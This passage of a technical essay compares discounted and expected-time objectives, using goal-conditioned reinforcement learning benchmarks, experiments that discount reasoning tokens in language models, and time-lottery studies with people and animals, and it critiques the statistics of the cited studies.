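| Imitation of the recorded runs | 31.5 | 2.4 | 31.8 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 25.2 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Implicit value learning | **44.4** | 32.0 | 1.4 |

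The new method is clearly best in the middle column. With images, it beats Contrastive Metric Distillation by about one standard error, too little to show that it is better. The paper reports that in the point maze it scores more than three times as high as Contrastive RL and Quasimetric RL. But implicit value learning scores 50% higher there, and plain imitation does about as well.

Implicit value learning has the highest score in the point maze, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on how methods treat luck. The method fits a value to each state, giving extra weight to better-than-average outcomes. It has no separate estimate for each action, so it can't tell a good action from good luck, and a random portal should expose this weakness.

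We can't attribute Quasimetric RL's low scores to randomness either, because with images it also scores below 1% in two mazes without portals. A later paper includes exploratory data for the walking robot in a large maze without portals, where Quasimetric RL scores 0.0% and Temporal Metric Distillation 0.9%. The mazes differ in layout, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but removing the portals clearly isn't enough to make either method score well.

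Tuning may also matter, because the 2025 paper sets the weight of the new rules according to how much randomness and stitching is expected in each environment, but takes most of the earlier methods' scores from OGBench's published reference results. At least one row of its results looks like a copying error. For the walking robot in a medium maze, three of the earlier methods have exactly the same scores and standard errors as they do for a humanoid robot on different data. This doesn't affect the portal mazes, but the table should be checked before anyone relies on averages across it.

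The most direct evidence comes from tests on the point maze with portals that remove one part of Temporal Metric Distillation at a time. Removing either of the two rules lowers success to about the level of Contrastive RL and Quasimetric RL, and removing contrastive learning lowers it further. So the one-step equation for E[γ^T] helps this system. The tests don't show whether the equation for expected time would help more or less, because every version keeps the discount.

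### Longer journeys

The later paper, *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025), describes a system that picks a waypoint a random number of steps later on the same recorded run, instead of looking one step ahead. If the waypoint w is k steps ahead, the system moves e^(−d((s, a), g)) towards γ^k × e^(−d(w, g)). Information about a distant goal then spreads through the network in far fewer updates.

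Learning over several steps has a weaker guarantee than the one-step rule because the recorded run reflects the choices of whoever produced it, good or bad. Zheng and colleagues prove only that the learned policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data, whereas the one-step rule leads in theory to the best policy.

In practice, the multistep system performed well despite its weaker guarantee. Over 19 OGBench data sets, it succeeded 36.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.7% for the best earlier method and 13.0% for Temporal Metric Distillation. In a maze that can take 4,000 steps to cross, it succeeded 27.6% of the time after training on short runs, while no other method exceeded 0.5%. On a real robot arm, it placed two objects in sequence in 10 of 15 trials, compared with 6 for the best alternative. It placed four objects in sequence in 2 of 15 trials, compared with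 none for the best alternative.

Zheng and colleagues claim a tenfold improvement for a humanoid robot in a giant maze. In their table, their method scores 26.5%, about four times the 6.3% of Temporal Metric Distillation and eight times the 3.3% of HIQL, a method that plans through subgoals. Three other methods have identical scores in this maze and in two unrelated manipulation tasks, which again suggests that someone copied numbers into the wrong rows.

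Success in the humanoid maze also depends heavily on the training procedure. With the same discount and network, the system never succeeds when waypoints are always one step ahead, succeeds 1.7% of the time when they are always 50 steps ahead, and succeeds 26.5% of the time with the mixture that Zheng and colleagues chose. Since changing the waypoints can move the success rate from 0 to 26.5%, a gap of ten or twenty points between two published methods is weak evidence about which objective is better.

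None of the 19 data sets has random portals, so the averages don't show how well the multistep rule works with them. They are also a weak test of the discount. Zheng and colleagues use γ = 0.995 on OGBench, so an arrival at step 4,000 has a discounted value of about two billionths, but the network can still represent it because −ln of that value is only about 20. And if travel times are nearly certain, the shortest route is best whatever γ is.

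When travel times are random, discounting can change which route is chosen even at γ = 0.995, which is close to 1. The courier takes the main road at this γ. But suppose every journey were ten times as long, so that the main road takes 100 steps and the lane takes 10 or 210. The lane still takes 10% longer on average, but discounting at γ = 0.995 makes it equivalent to a journey of exactly 86 steps, so she takes it. In a maze where journeys last hundreds of steps, a random portal could easily create such a choice.

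### What a success rate measures

OGBench results are success rates. Each test run ends after at most K steps, so a success rate estimates P(T ≤ K), the probability of reaching the goal within K steps. In the procedure of Kobanda and colleagues, the agent keeps moving until it is close enough to the goal or has used up a maximum number of steps.

This is the deadline objective, which for large K is close to the probability of ever reaching the goal. With K = 1,000, reaching the goal at step 10 scores the same as reaching it at step 900.

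So a method can be trained on discounted arrival and have the highest success rate, but that rate doesn't show whether it reaches the goal sooner on average. Modirshanechi and colleagues warn about training on one objective and testing on another, and their warning applies to the systems in these tables, including those that learn the successor distance.

A fairer test would train the same network twice on the same data, once averaging γ^d and once averaging d, in mazes where the two objectives favour different routes. The experimenter would record the arrival step of every run and use it to calculate the success rate, the discounted score, and the average of T with failures counted as K.

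An experiment would need many runs to detect a small difference in average time. In the longer version of the courier's problem, the lane is 10 steps slower on average, and its time has a standard deviation of 100 steps. With 50 runs, the average time on the lane has a standard error of 14 steps, too large to detect the difference reliably. Zheng and colleagues test each policy 50 times at three late stages of training, with eight training runs in most environments, for a total of 1,200 tests. If those tests were independent, the same number of runs on the lane would give a standard error of about 3 steps, small enough to detect the difference.

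### Language models that answer sooner

Ayoub and colleagues test their theorem on Blackwell-optimal policies by training language models with a discount on each reasoning token. If real training behaves as the theorem predicts, a γ close enough to 1 should shorten correct answers without lowering accuracy.

A model's reward for a response with k reasoning tokens is γ^k if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, plus an undiscounted bonus for the right format. The discount excludes the tokens of the final answer because accuracy on one test fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point when Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response. Accuracy fell because the model sometimes omitted formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

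They trained two smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on the school-level problems of GSM8K and the harder problems of MATH. They trained two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, on part of the DeepScaleR collection and tested them on other mathematics datasets. Accuracy is in percent and length is in tokens. The figure to the left of each arrow is for training without a discount.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average length | Reduction in length |
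|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 | 43% |
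| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 | 14% |

Responses became shorter in all twelve cases. In the first four, which are averages over three training runs, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. The accuracy gains in the later cases are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to less than two questions.

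Accuracy stayed stable partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values for each model and data set, kept those with training accuracy at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest responses. So the table shows that some γ keeps accuracy stable for each model, but not that a γ chosen in advance would do so.

In separate runs with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, lowering γ reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy. According to Ayoub and colleagues, the point where accuracy starts to drop is a response length that depends on the model and the question, not a universal value of γ.

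The formula shows how much accuracy a model could lose by giving shorter responses without lowering its discounted return. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B's responses became about 48 tokens shorter. If γ were 0.999 and lengths were fixed, the shorter responses at 86.8% accuracy would have the same discounted return as the longer ones at 91.1%. Accuracy held steady, which suggests that many of the removed tokens weren't helping.

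The two kinds of training also differed in more than the discount. A model with shorter responses trains on fewer tokens, so where this mattered, Ayoub and colleagues trained the discounted model on more responses or the undiscounted one on fewer. This evened out the number of tokens but gave the discounted model more responses to learn from, which might account for some of the gains in accuracy.

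Average length is also an imprecise test of the theorem because it includes wrong answers, whose length doesn't affect the discounted reward. On AIME 2025, more than 80% of Phi-4's answers were wrong with or without the discount, so shorter wrong answers alone could account for the 37% fall in average length. Training probably shortens both right and wrong answers, since a model has no advance information about which will be right, but separate averages would show whether the right answers became shorter.

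Most importantly, the comparison is between discounting and no time pressure. Comparing discounting with expected time would also require training a model with an undiscounted charge per token. The two training objectives could favour different response lengths even at equal accuracy. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a method that always takes 300 tokens, or by a guess that has even odds of taking 100 tokens if it works or 540 if the model has to start again. A charge per token favours the steady method, because the guess averages 320 tokens, but a discount favours the guess whenever γ is below about 0.9992. Detecting this effect would require the full distribution of response lengths, since a model that switched to the guess would use 20 more tokens on average and its response lengths would vary more.

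## Experiments with people and animals

The designer of a learning system chooses its objective, but researchers have to infer the objectives of people and animals from their choices between certain and uncertain waits. The usual test for people is a time lottery, which pays a fixed prize at a random date. For example, a lottery might pay $20 in one week with probability 0.75 and in five weeks otherwise, for an average wait of two weeks. The subject chooses between this lottery and $20 in exactly two weeks.

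In discounted expected utility, the standard economic model, people maximise the average of γ^T times the utility of the prize. The prize is the same in both options, so by Jensen's inequality everyone should choose the lottery, however impatient they are and however they feel about risking money. Hyperbolic discounting gives the same prediction.

The predicted preference can be very weak, though. Someone with γ = 0.99 per week, who values a prize in a year at about 59% of the same prize today, should value the lottery the same as a certain payment made about two and a half hours before the two-week date. A slight dislike of uncertainty would reverse the choice.

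### Hypothetical payments

Chesson and Viscusi presented such choices to business owners and managers in 2003. The survey went to 373 people, according to Berman and Kirstein (2021) in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*. *Time Lotteries* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) reports that about a third preferred the certain date. Discounted expected utility predicts that nobody would prefer it.

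In 2007 Onay and Öncüler asked 55 economics students about receiving 160 Turkish lira or losing 140. The students got a flat fee whatever they answered. The growth rates that Berman and Kirstein calculate for these choices imply that the random date was either one or eleven months away.

| Chance of one month | Average date | Chose the certain date for the gain | Chose the certain date for the loss |
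|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 months | 22% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 62% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 2 months | 75% | 7% |

Discounting predicts 0% throughout the gain column and 100% throughout the loss column, because variation in the date of a loss makes a discounting agent worse off. Most students chose as discounting predicts in the top row and did the opposite in the bottom row.

Onay and Öncüler suggest that people give small probabilities too much weight, which would explain both columns. In the top row, the unlikely date is the early one, which is attractive for a gain and unattractive for a loss. In the bottom row, the unlikely date is eleven months away, and the effect reverses. Mu and colleagues describe a person with the same pattern for gains, who avoids a small chance of a long wait but accepts a small chance of no wait.

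These figures come from the first study in Onay and Öncüler's paper. The paper also includes a survey of 146 business managers, who tended to prefer the certain date, according to Pan's *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022).

### Real payments

DeJarnette and colleagues asked 196 subjects at the University of Pennsylvania five questions each about time lotteries, and others about fixed delays and money gambles. At the end of the session, they paid each subject the outcome of one question drawn at random. One group faced delays of up to 12 weeks and the other of up to 5 weeks. The last two columns give the share of each group that chose the less variable dates. Where a row lists two dates without a percentage, they are equally likely.

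| Prize | Less variable (weeks) | More variable (weeks) | Long-delay group | Short-delay group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2 | 1 (75%) or 5 | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| $15 | 3 | 2 (90%) or 12 | 50.5% | – |
| $15 | 3 | 1 or 5 | – | 55.0% |
| $10 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 48.6% | 37.4% |
| $20 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 64.8% | – |
| $20 | 2 or 3 | 2 (75%) or 4 | – | 38.5% |
| $15 | 2 or 5 | 1 (75%) or 11 | 73.3% | – |
| $10 | 3 (75%) or 5 | 2 or 5 | – | 52.8% |

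Clearly, not everyone prefers more variable dates. But the table doesn't show a general dislike of them either. Over all five questions, the long-delay group chose the less variable dates 60.6% of the time and the short-delay group 47.9%. The best evidence of aversion is the question in the top row, which every subject answered first and on a separate sheet. About 61% of all subjects chose the certain date there, roughly three standard errors above an even split. (The working paper puts 91 subjects in the long-delay group and 105 in the short-delay group, but the percentages fit only if these numbers are the other way round.)

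DeJarnette and colleagues report that almost all subjects violated the prediction at least once. Only 2.9% of the long-delay group and 9.9% of the short-delay group chose the more variable dates all five times. But people who tossed a coin for every answer would do so 3.1% of the time, so one or two violations are weak evidence of a preference. The share who always chose the less variable dates is more informative. It was 12.4% in the long-delay group, four times what coin tosses would produce, and 3.3% in the short-delay group. So a minority of each group seems to have a firm preference, which is against timing risk in the long-delay group and for it in the short-delay group.

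Subjects also said how likely the early date had to be before they would give up a guaranteed date. By this measure, about half were averse to timing risk overall. On the two questions, the shares were 44% and 57% in the long-delay group and 54% and 41% in the short-delay group.

DeJarnette and colleagues argue that the difference between the groups also counts against discounting, because under discounting longer delays should make variable dates more attractive. But two of the five questions were identical for both groups, and on those the long-delay group chose the certain date about 10 percentage points more often. On the other three, the difference averaged 14 points, and much of that may therefore come from who happened to be in each group.

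Two other results are harder to reconcile with discounted expected utility. Based on their choices about delays of known length, 82% of the subjects had convex discount functions, yet they were about as averse to timing risk as the other subjects. Subjects who disliked money gambles also tended to dislike variable dates. In discounted expected utility, attitudes to money gambles depend on the utility of money and attitudes to variable dates depend on the discount function, so there is no reason to expect the two to be correlated.

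### Large prizes on early dates

One way to allow for aversion to timing risk is to apply a further increasing function φ to the discounted value before averaging, so that a person maximises

E[φ(γ^T u(x))],

where u(x) is the utility of prize x. When nothing is random, φ has no effect on choices, so the person still discounts exponentially. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that the person is averse to timing risk exactly when φ is more concave than the logarithm. With φ = ln and a fixed prize, the person minimises expected time. With φ(v) = −1/v, the objective is the risk-averse exponential one.

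The cost is a property that DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience. Suppose a person can choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

- A pays either $100 today or $20 tomorrow.
- B pays either $20 today or $100 tomorrow.

Both gambles have the same prizes, dates and odds, but A pairs the larger prize with the earlier date. A stochastically impatient person always prefers gambles like A. This preference seems about as reasonable as wanting $100 sooner rather than later, and anyone who maximizes discounted expected utility has it.

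Let γ be 0.9 per day and let utility equal the amount of money. The discounted values are 100 and 18 for A, and 20 and 90 for B. A has the higher average, 59 against 55. Both pairs multiply to 1,800, so their average logarithms are equal, but A's lower value is below B's. Anyone whose φ is more concave than the logarithm therefore picks B. With φ(v) = −1/v, for example, A scores −0.0328 and B scores −0.0306. Within this family of objectives, nobody can be both averse to timing risk and stochastically impatient.

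The conflict doesn't depend on φ. Suppose someone whose utility equals money discounts by 10% a week and prefers $20 in two weeks to an even chance of $20 in one week or three. For this person, $18 in one week is as good as $20 in two, and $18 in two weeks is as good as $20 in three. Now offer two new gambles with even odds:

- C pays either $20 in one week or $18 in two.
- D pays either $18 in one week or $20 in two.

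Stochastic impatience requires choosing C, but this person must prefer D. Both outcomes of D are as good to them as $20 in two weeks, so D is as good as the certain date. In C, we can replace $18 in two weeks with the equally good $20 in three weeks, which turns C into the random date, and this person prefers the certain date to the random one.

The only assumption this argument makes about risk is that replacing an outcome with an equally good one doesn't change the gamble's value. This can hold even for people who overweight small probabilities. The conflict remains under hyperbolic discounting, because a hyperbolic discounter is more patient about delays further in the future. For them, $18 in two weeks is no better than $20 in three weeks, so C is no better than the random date.

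A different discount function doesn't help either, because no score with a lower limit can produce aversion to timing risk at every delay. *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) even states that aversion is possible at only finitely many dates, but its proof shows only that the aversion must fade towards zero. For example, a person whose discount function takes the values 1, 3/4, 1/4, 3/16, 1/16 and so on, starting at date 0, is averse at every odd date, at least to a lottery between the dates just before and after it.

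The supplement also examines Epstein and Zin's model, which has separate parameters for risk aversion and for willingness to shift consumption between dates. People in this model can prefer a known date to an uncertain one if they are risk-averse enough. But the risk aversion they need grows without limit as the prize shrinks relative to their ordinary consumption, so the model explains choices over $10 or $20 poorly.

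### Keeping both properties

DeJarnette and colleagues offer two solutions in the published version. One gives up stochastic impatience and uses φ. The other keeps stochastic impatience and relaxes the independence principle across dates, but still applies the principle to gambles that pay on a single date.

Pan finds a third that is consistent with expected utility. The argument about C and D fails if people become less patient about later delays, which economists call future bias. Such people prefer $18 in two weeks to $20 in three, so they prefer C to the random date and may also prefer it to the certain date.

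One of Pan's objectives gives each prize a positive number w, which is smaller for better prizes, and amounts to minimising the average of

(T² + w)^0.75.

Suppose a large prize has w = 1 and a small one has w = 2. Lower scores are better. The large prize scores 3.34 if it arrives at date 2 for certain, and 3.65 if it is equally likely to arrive at date 1 or date 3, so the person is averse to timing risk. An even chance of the large prize at date 1 or the small one at date 3 scores 3.86. An even chance of the small prize at date 1 or the large one at date 3 scores 3.95, so the person is also stochastically impatient.

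This proves that the two properties can coexist, but only experiments can show whether real people combine them in this way. Pan cites experiments in which people became less patient about later delays, as most of Takeuchi's subjects did, and older experiments in which people became more patient. Most subjects in the Pennsylvania experiment had convex discount functions, but this doesn't settle the question, because a discount function can be convex over the range of an experiment and still show future bias. A better test would be to check whether the people who avoid timing risk are the ones who become less patient about later delays.

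### Growth rates of wealth

Berman and Kirstein start from the rate at which a person's wealth grows. In the $20 lottery, the person gains $20 per week if the money comes after one week and $4 per week if it comes after five. The expected rate is $16 per week, while payment on the certain date gives $10 per week. But by the repeated-task argument, someone who plays the lottery repeatedly also gains $10 per week in the long run.

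A person who maximises the long-run rate is indifferent to timing risk, and one who maximises the average of the rates seeks it. Berman and Kirstein compare these predictions with the choices in the two experiments. In both, more people made choices that contradicted discounting when the average of the rates was further above the long-run rate. This gap accounts for 67% of the variation in how many people did so across the ten choices that DeJarnette and colleagues offered, and 76% across Onay and Öncüler's six. Berman and Kirstein conclude that the long-run rate fits human behaviour better than discounted expected utility does.

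The data don't support the long-run rate as strongly as that suggests. If people are indifferent, the theory doesn't predict that 73% will avoid the more variable dates in one question and 63% will choose them in another, as Berman and Kirstein acknowledge. The average of the rates also corresponds to discounting by 1/t, which is extremely steep. It makes the $20 lottery as good as a certain payment after 1.25 weeks, whereas at γ = 0.99 per week the lottery is as good as a certain payment only a few hours before the two-week date. Evidence against the 1/t prediction is therefore of little use in judging the prediction at γ = 0.99.

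Berman and Kirstein also mislabel choices in the three of Onay and Öncüler's six cases that involve losses. They count the students who went against discounting as averse to timing risk, but in these cases those students chose the random date. If we instead count choices of the certain date in all six cases, the relationship disappears.

Berman and Kirstein propose experiments in which the long-run rate no longer predicts indifference. A researcher could offer a choice between the $20 lottery and a certain payment after 1.5 weeks. People who maximise the long-run rate would take the certain payment, and people who average the rates would take the lottery. People averse to timing risk would also take the certain payment, so the researcher should add a second choice in which the certain payment comes slightly later than two weeks. Someone who maximises the long-run rate would then take the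 lottery, while someone sufficiently averse to timing risk would still take the certain payment.

### Animals waiting for food

Animals behave much more uniformly than people. Berman and Kirstein cite two surveys from the mid-1990s in which Bateson and Kacelnik found that animals of many species consistently preferred a variable delay to food over a fixed delay with the same average.

Biologists have compared the same two rates to explain this. The long-run rate is the average amount of food divided by the average delay, and it predicts indifference. The average of the rates divides food by delay for each meal first, so short delays have a large influence, and it predicts a preference for variable delays. Convex discounting predicts one too. The theories differ in how strong they expect the preference to be. An experimenter can measure this by adjusting the fixed delay until the animal chooses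 both options equally often. Suppose a bird waits either 2 or 18 seconds with equal probability:

| Rule | Equally good fixed delay |
|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 10 seconds |
| Average of rates, counting a 30-second pause after each meal | 8.4 seconds |
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 per second | 7.0 seconds |
| Hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + t) | 4.2 seconds |
| Average of rates, counting only the delay | 3.6 seconds |

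A preference for variable delays therefore rules out the long-run rate, but not exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting or averaging rates. A single measurement wouldn't separate these three, because changing γ, the hyperbolic parameter k or the pause would change their predictions. Hyperbolic discounting and averaging rates are particularly hard to tell apart, since 1/(1 + kt) is nearly proportional to 1/t when k is large.

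If a bird averages rates and ignores the pause, it will choose the variable option even over a fixed delay of 5 seconds, and so get half as much food per second of waiting. Stephens and Krebs, whom Berman and Kirstein cite, point out that no clear mechanism in the bird's life corresponds to the average of rates. Kacelnik suggests that the process behind one-off choices evolved for repeated events. That could explain why an animal would maximise its long-run rate even in a single choice, but not why it would prefer variable delays.

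The human and animal results need not conflict, because the tasks are very different. Animals learn the delays by waiting through them, usually for food that they eat at once. The people in these experiments read a description of the odds and made a few choices about money that would arrive weeks later.

### From choices to objectives

Even with real payments, a choice between dates can reflect doubts about collecting the money rather than an attitude to timing risk. In one question, 73% of the long-delay group preferred equal chances of receiving $15 in two or five weeks to a 75% chance of receiving it in one week and a 25% chance of receiving it in eleven. Subjects had to return to the laboratory to collect the money, and the eleventh week may have fallen after the end of term. Suppose a subject maximises discounted expected utility with γ = 0.99 per week and fully trusts the earlier dates.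 That subject would prefer the less variable option if there were more than a 0.4% chance of missing the payment in week eleven, and would therefore appear averse to timing risk.

Distrust has this effect only if it applies mainly to late dates, because a constant weekly chance of losing the payment is equivalent to a lower γ.

People also prefer a certain date because it helps them plan, but this can't explain much in this experiment. DeJarnette and colleagues rolled the dice at the end of the session, so subjects knew all their payment dates before they left the room. The courier's customers don't know when she will arrive until she does, so they may dislike variable arrival times more than the students did.

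The date also matters less when the prize is money. A student with savings can spend $20 today whether the payment comes in one week or five, so the date the student chooses may have little effect on when they enjoy the prize. The date matters more for a parcel, because the customer can't use it before it arrives.

These experiments don't show which objective a designer should choose. DeJarnette and colleagues see no good argument that people ought to seek timing risk, but their subjects' behaviour doesn't prove that people ought to avoid it either. Whether the courier should take the lane or the bypass depends on what her employer and customers want.
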